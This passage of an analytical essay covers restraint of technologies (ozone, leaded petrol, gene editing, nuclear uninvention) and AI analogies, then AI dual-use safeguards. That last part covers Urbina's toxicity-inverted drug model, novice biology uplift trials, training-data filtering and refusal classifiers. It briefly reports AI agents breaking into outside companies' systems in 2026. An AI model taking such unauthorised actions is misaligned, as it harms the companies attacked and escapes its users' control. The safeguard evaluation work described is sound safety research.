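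The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments kept their policies. More recent estimates for the Antarctic are later. When American government scientists reported in November on the 2026 ozone hole, The Pulse of NH put the expected recovery in the 2070s. The full report of the next official assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

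The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this use are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade.

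Even if these later dates are right, people will have reversed a global effect within about a century of discovering it. The recovery will not undo the skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light has caused in the meantime.

### Leaded petrol

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. The next year five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning, and sales stopped while a government committee investigated. It found no grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Leaded exhaust poisons people slowly, so drivers did not collapse as the refinery workers had. For decades the industry paid for much of the research on whether the exhaust was poisoning people.

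The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were installing to cut other pollution. It banned the fuel for road vehicles in 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

The bans on leaded petrol stopped most new harm, and children born later soon had far less lead in their blood. The bans did much less for people who had already grown up breathing it, because lead does lifelong damage to a child's developing brain. Drugs can remove some of the lead from the blood, but a large American trial found that this did not improve children's test scores. Lead also remains in the soil beside old roads.

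### Gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by changing a gene called CCR5. The girls could pass this change on to their own children. A third child was born in 2019 to another couple in the project.

Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's experiment, which produced the first gene-edited babies. Chinese guidelines already forbade it, but they had not stopped him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who had announced similar plans, did not go ahead. In the years that followed no other scientist announced such a birth, although many laboratories have the equipment to edit an embryo.

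This restraint has not faced a hard test, because few couples need embryo editing. Most who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. By late 2025 some American start-ups were raising money to work on embryo editing, and a safer method would make it more attractive. The effects on the three children are permanent, because doctors cannot restore the original gene in every cell of the body.

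| Case | Who decided | Why it held or failed | Product reversed? | Knowledge reversed? | Effects reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | Central government, lords and villages | Never abandoned; limits on use held during a long peace | No | No | Private violence declined |
| Biological weapons | US president, then governments by treaty | US had little need of them; Soviet Union cheated without inspections | In the US | No | One test island cleaned; deaths permanent |
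| South Africa's nuclear weapons | One government | The threat had faded and isolation was costly | Yes | Partly; papers destroyed | Almost none to reverse |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Governments by treaty | Few makers, substitutes, clear measurements | Mostly | No | Partly; Antarctic recovery around 2066 or the 2070s |
| Leaded petrol | National governments | Industry resisted for decades; new cars needed unleaded fuel | For cars, by 2021 | No | Not for people already harmed |
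| Heritable gene editing | One scientist, then courts and regulators | Guidelines failed once; punishment and low demand have helped since | Openly announced use stopped | No | No |

### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

People did not get rid of the knowledge in any of these cases. This fits Forge's view that knowledge of how to make a weapon seems to last forever. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that it need not last. They distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal, is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could.

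MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers that making a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which new designers get by working with experienced ones. If design stopped and the old designers died without successors, that knowledge would be lost. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have the textbooks but would have to partly reinvent it, so nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense".

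Britain's first bomb fits this argument. British scientists had worked on the American project during the war, yet Britain needed more than five years, from January 1947 to October 1952, to build and test a bomb. The Americans had taken about three. But Britain also had much less money, which could explain the delay even if no skill had been lost.

Better evidence comes from the American weapons laboratories after nuclear testing ended. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists trying to train successors on simulations and to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s. Even a new glue could make them doubt that an ageing weapon would still work. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material in one of its warheads, and then took years to relearn the process.

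The Fogbank episode suggests the objection that a rich state can recover lost skills if it wants them enough. The Manhattan Project went from almost nothing to a working bomb in about three years, with no experienced designers and no certainty that a bomb was possible. A state starting again today would know that it was possible and would have far better computers. Losing the tacit knowledge would therefore probably delay such a state by years rather than generations.

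In the 1960s the American government's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The aim, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to find out whether a small nation could produce a credible design. They succeeded, but only on paper. They never had to cast plutonium or make explosives fire at the same instant, which is where tacit skill matters most. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, also lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and a test site among the things a state would need. South Africa kept its uranium when it disarmed, so its disarmament is easier to reverse than the destruction of its papers suggests.

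A delay of a few years could still be valuable. Some advocates of disarmament think that states without nuclear weapons could deter one another with the ability to rebuild them. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes the analyst Ford, who accepts that the knowledge may never disappear but warns that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be "terribly hard". This difficulty makes the threat to rebuild less reliable, but it also gives inspectors more time to notice an attempt. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of skill as only one part of making disarmament last, which also involves dismantling the institutions and materials that support the weapons.

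Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* observes that people abandon bad ideas, such as Edward Teller's plan to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs, without forgetting them. This is true of things nobody wants, but it is less reassuring about weapons that several governments still consider essential.

The uninvention argument applies poorly to software. A computer file is explicit knowledge under the definition that Physics Today quotes. An exact copy of a program works as well as the original, and the person running it need not understand how it was made. The same is true of an AI model whose developer has published the weights. Unlike an atomic bomb in a museum, a stored model can be copied, and someone with enough computers could run a million copies.

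Making a new and better model is more like making a bomb. Engineers learn on the job how to prepare data and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, and they don't write all of it down. If every company stopped training large models for thirty years, much of this skill would probably disappear. But people would still have the old models and the published research, and a capable old model could help them relearn the rest. Losing this skill might therefore slow AI progress, but existing copies would keep their abilities. A shortage of chips would be a more promising limit on those copies, because chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and can't be downloaded.

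### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Stopping before a technology is in use avoids most of these problems. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers brainstormed, asked other people and searched related writing for examples, then chose a promising one to study.

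They have investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives these findings:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by deliberate intervention, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Many countries have blocked nuclear power or slowed it down, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
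- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had approval.

The estimates are rough. For the covid case, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at 100,000 to a million lives, while the summary of findings gives it as "many thousands".

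AI Impacts finds that in all three cases social disapproval did much to hold the technology back, especially when a regulator could enforce it. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists had the most influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

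Restraint also reinforced itself. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until rules and protests slowed construction around 1970. With fewer plants being built, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition has prevented the experiments that might show it.

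AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but it is unclear that the companies making them would have earned more, and a company that passes up a benefit to other people has not resisted much. AI companies can charge for what their models do, so they are probably more tempted than anyone in the three cases. An inspector can also recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

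These cases are evidence that people can stop a technology, but not that they choose the right ones to stop. AI Impacts considers present nuclear safety rules a grave mistake. If so, society used its control badly, and people died whom cheaper nuclear power would have saved.

### What the cases can prove

South Africa and lead show that people sometimes give up a powerful technology but cannot always undo harm once they recognise it. These cases don't show how often restraint works, because nobody has a list of all the attempts. Six successes would be a success rate of 60 per cent if there were ten serious attempts, but 1 per cent if there were 600. AI Impacts names CFCs, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon as further plausible cases, but has not investigated them.

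Some apparent successes are false. For decades, people outside Japan cited a Japanese disarmament that never happened. In 1980, anyone who trusted official statements would have believed that the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons. Such mistakes mostly make restraint look more common than it is, because governments hide their violations of a ban but have good reason to publicize their compliance.

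Efforts to restrain a technology are often said to succeed when there are few producers, a good substitute and visible harm. The ozone treaty met all three conditions. A few companies made most CFCs, they had other chemicals to sell, and satellites produced pictures of the ozone hole. Violations could also be detected. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC again. Others traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

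Leaded petrol shows that a technology can be harder to restrain when few companies make it. A handful of companies made the additive, so they could more easily defend it together. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also stopped knocking, so the companies had a substitute. But because the public could not see the harm, the small number of producers and the existence of a substitute did little to restrain leaded petrol for half a century.

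The Soviet programme is harder to reconcile with the list. As in the United States, the government was the only producer and had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but the Soviet government continued its programme while the United States ended its own. The deaths at Sverdlovsk did not end the Soviet programme either, because officials could hide their cause. Gene editing does not fit the list for a different reason: restraint has lasted for years even though many laboratories could break it.

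These results depended more on how much the people in charge still wanted the technology than on how many producers there were. Nixon and de Klerk gave up weapons they had little use for, and few parents need an edited embryo. The chemical companies gave up CFCs when they could make money from the replacements. Where leaders still wanted the technology, as in the Soviet Union, a promise without inspection failed.

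AI only partly meets these conditions. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but far more people can run an open-weight model. A less capable model can replace a dangerous one for many jobs, but not for customers who are paying for the extra capability. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company can complain. A slow loss of skill among people who rely on AI could go unnoticed for much longer, as lead poisoning did.

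## How analogies shape the debate, and whether they change minds

Someone who cites leaded petrol as a warning about AI is arguing from analogy, as is someone who calls AI a tool. People can at least check the history of leaded petrol against records. Most comparisons in public debate are much shorter, such as "AI is the new electricity" or "the genie is out of the bottle", and listeners have to work out what is supposed to follow.

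### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy lists features that a new case shares with a known one, then infers that they share a further feature too. For example, medicines help most patients and badly hurt a few, and trials find many of the dangers before the drugs go on sale. AI systems also help most users and hurt a few, so trials before release should find many of their dangers too.

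An argument from analogy is only as good as the connection between the features two things share and the further feature it infers. Drug trials work because a pill affects patients in much the same way as it affected the trial's volunteers. An AI model may behave differently after release, when thousands of people look for ways to misuse it. That difference weakens the argument that trials would also work for AI, because it removes part of the reason they work for drugs. Other differences, such as that pills are physical objects, don't affect the argument. A weak analogy doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Trials of AI may still find most of the dangers, but the record of drug trials would no longer be a good reason to expect it.

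In *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors for AI, Matthijs Maas says that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That is true of the analogy itself, but a prediction someone draws from it can be wrong.

### Five common comparisons

People who hold the neutrality thesis often compare technology to a knife. The comparison places control with the user, which suggests that the law should punish people who stab others and not knife makers. It also makes the product look easy to withdraw, since the police can take a knife away, although they can't undo a fatal wound. User control works fairly well for knives because each stab takes a separate human decision and reaches one person. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps after its user has stopped watching, and a fraudster with a language model can write to thousands of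 people overnight. The comparison also hides the control that AI developers have through safeguards, because knife makers have no similar way to prevent stabbings.

Calling AI a tool can still be useful. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* describes a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who argue that words such as "assistant" and "ally" shift responsibility away from people, while "tool" keeps it with the radiologist. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that people can control AI.

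Fire is a better guide to harm that spreads beyond the user. One careless household can burn down a street, so people control fire through building rules and fire brigades as well as individual care. They can put a fire out, but they can't restore what it burned or make the world forget how to light one. The comparison fails for AI because fire always behaves the same way, so what firefighters learn stays true, whereas AI models change within months and a criminal who finds one method blocked will try another. A fire also goes out when its fuel is gone, while a stored copy of a model remains.

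The comparison with electricity suggests that AI will end up in almost everything and that governments should regulate AI products rather than the underlying models, much as they might regulate appliances rather than current. It makes each use of AI look reversible, because anyone can switch off a lamp, but it also suggests that a society dependent on AI could hardly give it up. The warning about dependence is plausible. The conclusion about regulation is weaker, because a power company cannot supply current that works for a hospital's drill but not for a burglar's, whereas an AI developer can at least try to make its model distinguish between such uses. A power company can also cut off any customer, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

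The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that control belongs to governments, which can guard scarce materials and count warheads. Governments can also dismantle the weapons, as South Africa did, even if some of the knowledge survives. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the usual objections to this comparison. A nuclear weapon is one kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Private companies do much of the research on AI, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the risks. These differences matter both for controlling AI and for undoing its effects. An inspector who can count warheads has no similar way to count copies of a file, and a state that gave up AI would lose translation software and medical scanning tools along with its AI weapons.

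The genie out of the bottle is the most pessimistic of the five analogies, because it implies that control ended with the release and cannot be regained. It is also the weakest as an argument. Genies are fictional, so there is no known case to reason from, and the image can only illustrate a conclusion that the speaker already holds. Even in the *Thousand and One Nights*, the fisherman tricks the genie back into the jar. The image fits an open-weight model better than one that a company keeps on its own servers. It also treats AI as a single genie, although a developer that has published one model can still decide not to publish the next.

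Comparing AI to a knife implies that its users control it, while comparing it to a genie implies that nobody can. People can use either analogy to argue against regulation, claiming in the first case that the government need only punish those who misuse AI and in the second that rules would be pointless.

### How comparisons enter policy

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI collects 55 analogies that experts, officials and the public have used for AI, including a tool, a brain, a mirror, a weapon of mass destruction, a pollutant and "the new electricity". He describes five ways such comparisons can affect policy but doesn't rank the analogies.

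Analogies shape the debate partly by influencing what people invent. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns in the Soviet Union attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between human beings and machines, and the dominant view became that computers were "tools to think with", not "thinking machines". Soviet research moved towards managing large systems, while the United States later spent $1 billion on a ten-year programme to build machines that think. The tool metaphor may not have caused this difference by itself, because the state that promoted it also controlled scientists' jobs and budgets.

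Comparisons also influence which academic fields study a technology and which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigns that emphasised gruesome injuries helped to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, though a similar approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". The way an issue is described can also favour one kind of law. If officials call AI a product, they will tend to apply product safety rules, which may not cover dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model, before it has a product to sell.

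The fifth route is through the courts, where each side offers its own analogy. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of training pictures. Critics of that description replied that the systems are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture without keeping it. The collage analogy gives a judge who accepts it a reason to find infringement, while the inspector analogy supports a finding of fair use.

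Analogies accompanied the decisions in these cases, but this does not show that they caused them. Lawyers choose comparisons that help their clients, so the desired conclusion often comes before the analogy. A judge may also decide on other grounds and use the comparison to explain the decision.

### What a poor match can still teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and concluded that the comparison can be useful despite the differences between the two technologies. Writers often use it in ways that don't require the technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to dominate through superintelligent AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Others use nuclear history to make ambitious ideas respectable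 enough to discuss, or to warn about policies that failed.

Hatz's clearest warning is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and had the sole right to do dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, describe the years after the war as a rare period in which powerful people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb. The plan still failed, which they attribute to growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

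Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries. They infer that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in another country's lead, and that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers see restraint as in their own interest.

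That inference doesn't depend on AI resembling uranium, so Hatz is right that a very different technology can be instructive. But the two cases must still share whatever explains the outcome, which here is distrust between rival states. If Stalin would have rejected any plan that denied him a bomb, however fair, the lesson about fairness would be weak even for nuclear weapons.

In the review, Ord also documents how Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concludes that the leading AI team could not count on a long head start for safety work, because its ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. This analogy is fairly strong, because people can take ideas out of an AI lab just as they took information out of Los Alamos.

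Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how writers use the comparison, but they cannot show how often it has misled people, because a writer who found it useless would have had little reason to write one.

### The comparisons that Americans choose

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" in their own words. They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, and had 11,790 usable answers. They used software to group similar answers and then refined the groups by hand, which left 20 main metaphors. These are some of them:

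| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No significant trend |
| Brain | 10% | No significant trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Genie | 4% | No significant trend |
| Teacher | 3% | Rising |
| Friend | 2% | Rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | No significant trend |

"Tool" was among the most common categories of answer, but only one person in ten gave an answer in it, even though it included calculators, engines and Swiss Army knives. Metaphors that made AI sound human became 34 per cent more common over the period. The metaphors also became warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent.

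This move away from machine analogies does not clearly show that people were moving away from the control claim. An assistant takes orders, so someone who switches from calling AI a computer to calling it an assistant may still think that people are in charge. The genie is also ambiguous, because most people who chose it were thinking of AI's seemingly magical abilities rather than the difficulty of getting a genie back into the bottle.

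People's metaphors also helped predict how far they trusted AI. Making Science Public cites this as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust, but a correlation can't show that, since someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it. To find out whether a comparison changes minds, researchers have to decide at random who reads it.

### Beasts and viruses

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in a city. The text described the crime as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version were keener on law and order, and readers of the virus version gave more weight to treating the causes. The Institute for Law & AI review points out that a majority of both groups favoured law and order, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority but did not reverse it.

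In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce even this effect in four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the text without the metaphor. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphors again had an effect, and argued that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime. The effect depends so much on the materials and the year that it is weak evidence that a single word can decide a policy debate.

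### Describing AI in human terms

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a similar test on AI. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and produced two versions of each. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. After they excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, of whom 718 had read one of these versions and 97 had read a warning about catastrophic risks.

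They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. These included how much responsibility people gave to users, to developers and to the AI itself, and whether humans might lose control. The result was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers. The evidence was less complete for language models alone, where the result on loss of control was also inconclusive.

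People who read the warning about catastrophe came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). But the evidence favoured little or no change in how they divided responsibility between users and developers, and it was inconclusive on whether their views about loss of control changed.

The warning's effects, though large, are also less certain than they appear. Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, so part of the change could be due to harder questions the second time. The result on AI's overall effect does not have that problem. One passage in the warning compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, but the experiment cannot separate this comparison's influence from that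 of the rest of the text.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) claims that describing AI in human terms in policy can make developers and institutions seem less in charge. The experiment is evidence against this for ordinary readers, at least immediately after reading, because their opinions about developers' responsibility hardly depended on the wording. The claim could still be true of contracts and regulations, where the wording may determine who is held responsible for a failure.

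### Telling people that humans are involved

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates on how to build support for regulation and for the view that AI's harms are a matter of social justice. It found that the public tends to think of AI as an objective tool and to blame misuse on "bad actors", which makes people underestimate the need to regulate the industry. It therefore recommends that advocates explain how people are involved at every stage and describe AI as a technology that humans control.

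The FrameWorks Institute says it tested its messages on 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. In the third wave, 3,379 people read one of 14 short messages or no message at all, about 225 people per group. Two messages described the people who choose the data, design the system, monitor it and interpret the results, and one of these added that human biases affect the system's output. According to the institute's methods supplement, the two messages lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.42 and 6.23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with reading nothing. Only one of these results was statistically significant.

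These effects are small, and there are reasons to discount them further. Both messages included the claim that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it". Respondents then answered a question about whether AI needs human input, so some may simply have repeated what they had just read. With 14 messages and a 5 per cent threshold, an average of 0.7 messages would also appear effective on any given question by chance alone.

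Comparing two other messages is more informative. Describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 points, which was not statistically significant. A version that said AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised agreement by a significant 6.50 points. As in the study by Hou and colleagues, what the text said seems to have mattered more than the image it used.

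Even a large effect would show only that the message was persuasive, not that it was true. In the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups and interviews, people who had feared that AI might one day take over were reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. But a machine doesn't have to be conscious to do something its owners did not intend. The AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 did so whether or not they were conscious. The institute counts it as a success that such fears moved into the background. That makes sense for an organisation that wants to discuss discrimination, but people's reassurance is not evidence for the control claim.

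### Telling people that the change may be permanent

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) came closer to the reversal claim in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an experiment on how people in the United Kingdom react when officials hand work to AI. The 1,198 people in the analysis each read three short descriptions, one each about taxes, welfare and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. Other versions kept the benefits but added a paragraph about a risk, such as the government coming to depend on AI and losing the staff who could do the job without it.

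Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that people were losing control over important government decisions and over decisions that affected their own lives. The average rating was 4.14 after the description of human officials and 5.43 after the description that mentioned dependence. The share of participants above the midpoint rose from 45.4 to 81.6 per cent.

Part of this rise came from describing AI's benefits, which alone raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, although it also raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. The warning about dependence added the remaining 0.9 points or so. Two other warnings, that people could not challenge the AI's decisions and that they could not understand them, had almost the same effect. This suggests that people may have been reacting more to bad news about AI in general than to the idea that the change was permanent.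 No version described the risks of relying on human officials, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a warning about those risks would have been just as alarming.

These effects are much larger than those of human-like wording, but the experiment measured only how people feel. It is good evidence that people dislike being unable to go back, but it doesn't show whether they could. People may feel powerless about a system that officials could replace in a week, and a government may depend heavily on a system that its citizens have never heard of.

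### Repeated exposure and policymakers

All these AI experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a text, so they cannot show how long any change lasts. A person alarmed by a warning may have forgotten it a week later. Wording that has no visible effect in one sitting may also affect people who see it every day for years. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect. A simple comparison of two groups of about 360 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Measuring people twice can reduce that margin, but the study could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, which would matter in a close election.

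To test repeated exposure, researchers would have to follow the same people for months while varying what they read. The survey by Cheng and colleagues lasted more than a year, but it recruited new people each month and did not control what they read. Outside a laboratory, people also hear competing comparisons, such as AI as a tool and AI as a weapon, and their effects may cancel out.

Whether analogies influence policymakers is even less certain, because none of these experiments were designed to test legislators, judges or executives. Officials have advisers and settled interests, which may make them harder to sway than members of the public. But they also have to make quick decisions about technologies they don't know well, which makes a familiar comparison tempting. The same applies to executives who believe nobody can slow AI down.

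An analogy can also affect policy without changing what most people believe. If a legislature defines AI as a product, companies must follow the rules for products, even if every voter thinks of AI as an assistant. Public surveys would not detect this effect. Researchers could look for it by giving officials different analogies for the same AI system and comparing the rules they draft.

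## Trials of keeping the good uses of AI while blocking the harmful ones

Experiments can test whether a developer can keep one use of an AI model's abilities and remove another. An early one showed how closely good and harmful uses can be linked. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported on a model that proposed molecules for new medicines and avoided any it predicted would be toxic. When they changed it to favour toxic molecules instead, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

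The model could do this because it could predict which molecules were toxic, and without that ability it would have proposed more dangerous medicines. But nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment did not establish that they were as toxic as predicted or that anyone could have produced them. The researchers were also experts using their own software, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

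Newer models for biology raise the same problem. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that can design antibodies against influenza, which someone could also misuse to help a virus attach to its host's cells. Such models increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments. This replaces some laboratory work, but people still have to make the medicine or weapon itself.

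### Whether beginners can use what a model knows

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners do work in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

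Only 4 people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These results don't show that the models helped, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. They estimated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

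By other measures, the models seem to have helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the main one proved inconclusive, so it deserves less weight, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

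Models help beginners much more with tests on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. But an experiment takes more than a written answer, and a beginner may not notice that the answer is wrong or know what to ask next. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers on the DNA sequence analysis task. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

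Some laboratory skill is also tacit, like a bomb designer's, and video may teach it better than text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But tacit skill cannot be the whole explanation, because growing cells also requires it, and the beginners found that much easier than the researchers had expected.

The trial supports only limited conclusions about later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whom a new weapon would require. Anthropic based this judgement on automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and an exercise with PhD-level biologists. None of these put beginners in a laboratory, so the judgement and the trial don't contradict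 each other. The trial is a good reason to doubt that test scores translate directly into weapons, but a poor guide to how much help a 2026 model gives. It also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on text with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out, and comparing them with models trained on the unfiltered text. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and about the same performance on unrelated ones. These models also withstood later attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models whose safeguards were added after training.

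This resistance matters most for open-weight models. Developers cannot recall these models, but every copy of a filtered model has the same gap in its knowledge. The gap may not be permanent, because people can remove some safeguards from a model they hold. Filtering also does not stop a model from looking up the missing information.

Filtering training data is better at separating one topic from another than at separating the good uses of a topic from the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A model trained without material on venom would give a poisoner little help, but it would also be less useful for finding similar drugs. It would have the same limits for a scientist the developer trusted, so the developer would need a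 second model to serve that scientist. Filtering is therefore most attractive for material that few honest users need.

### Refusing requests

Developers can also leave the knowledge in a model and control its use through refusals and screening programs called classifiers. Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Anthropic's model that anyone can use, has a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A simple program uses signals inside the model to pick out conversations about the subject, and a second AI model then helps decide which to block. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable model, so the user may still get an answer.

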